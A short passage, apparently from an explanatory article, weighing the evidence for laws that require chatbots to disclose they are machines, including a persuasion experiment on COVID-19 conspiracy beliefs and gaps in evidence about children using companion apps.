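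The trial provides less evidence about people who don't know they are talking to a chatbot. In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, a chatbot persuaded people more when they thought it was human, so telling them the truth might reduce its influence. But that chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, so reducing its influence would have left people's beliefs less accurate. People can't tell whether advice is good just by learning that it came from a chatbot, just as investors couldn't when a bank disclosed its interest in which fund they chose.

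A law can still be justified because people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a machine, whether or not the notice improves their decisions. There is also little evidence about children, whom some of these laws aim to protect. Most participants in the labelling trial were aged 25 to 44, and each talked to the chatbot only once, whereas a child might use a companion app every day for months.
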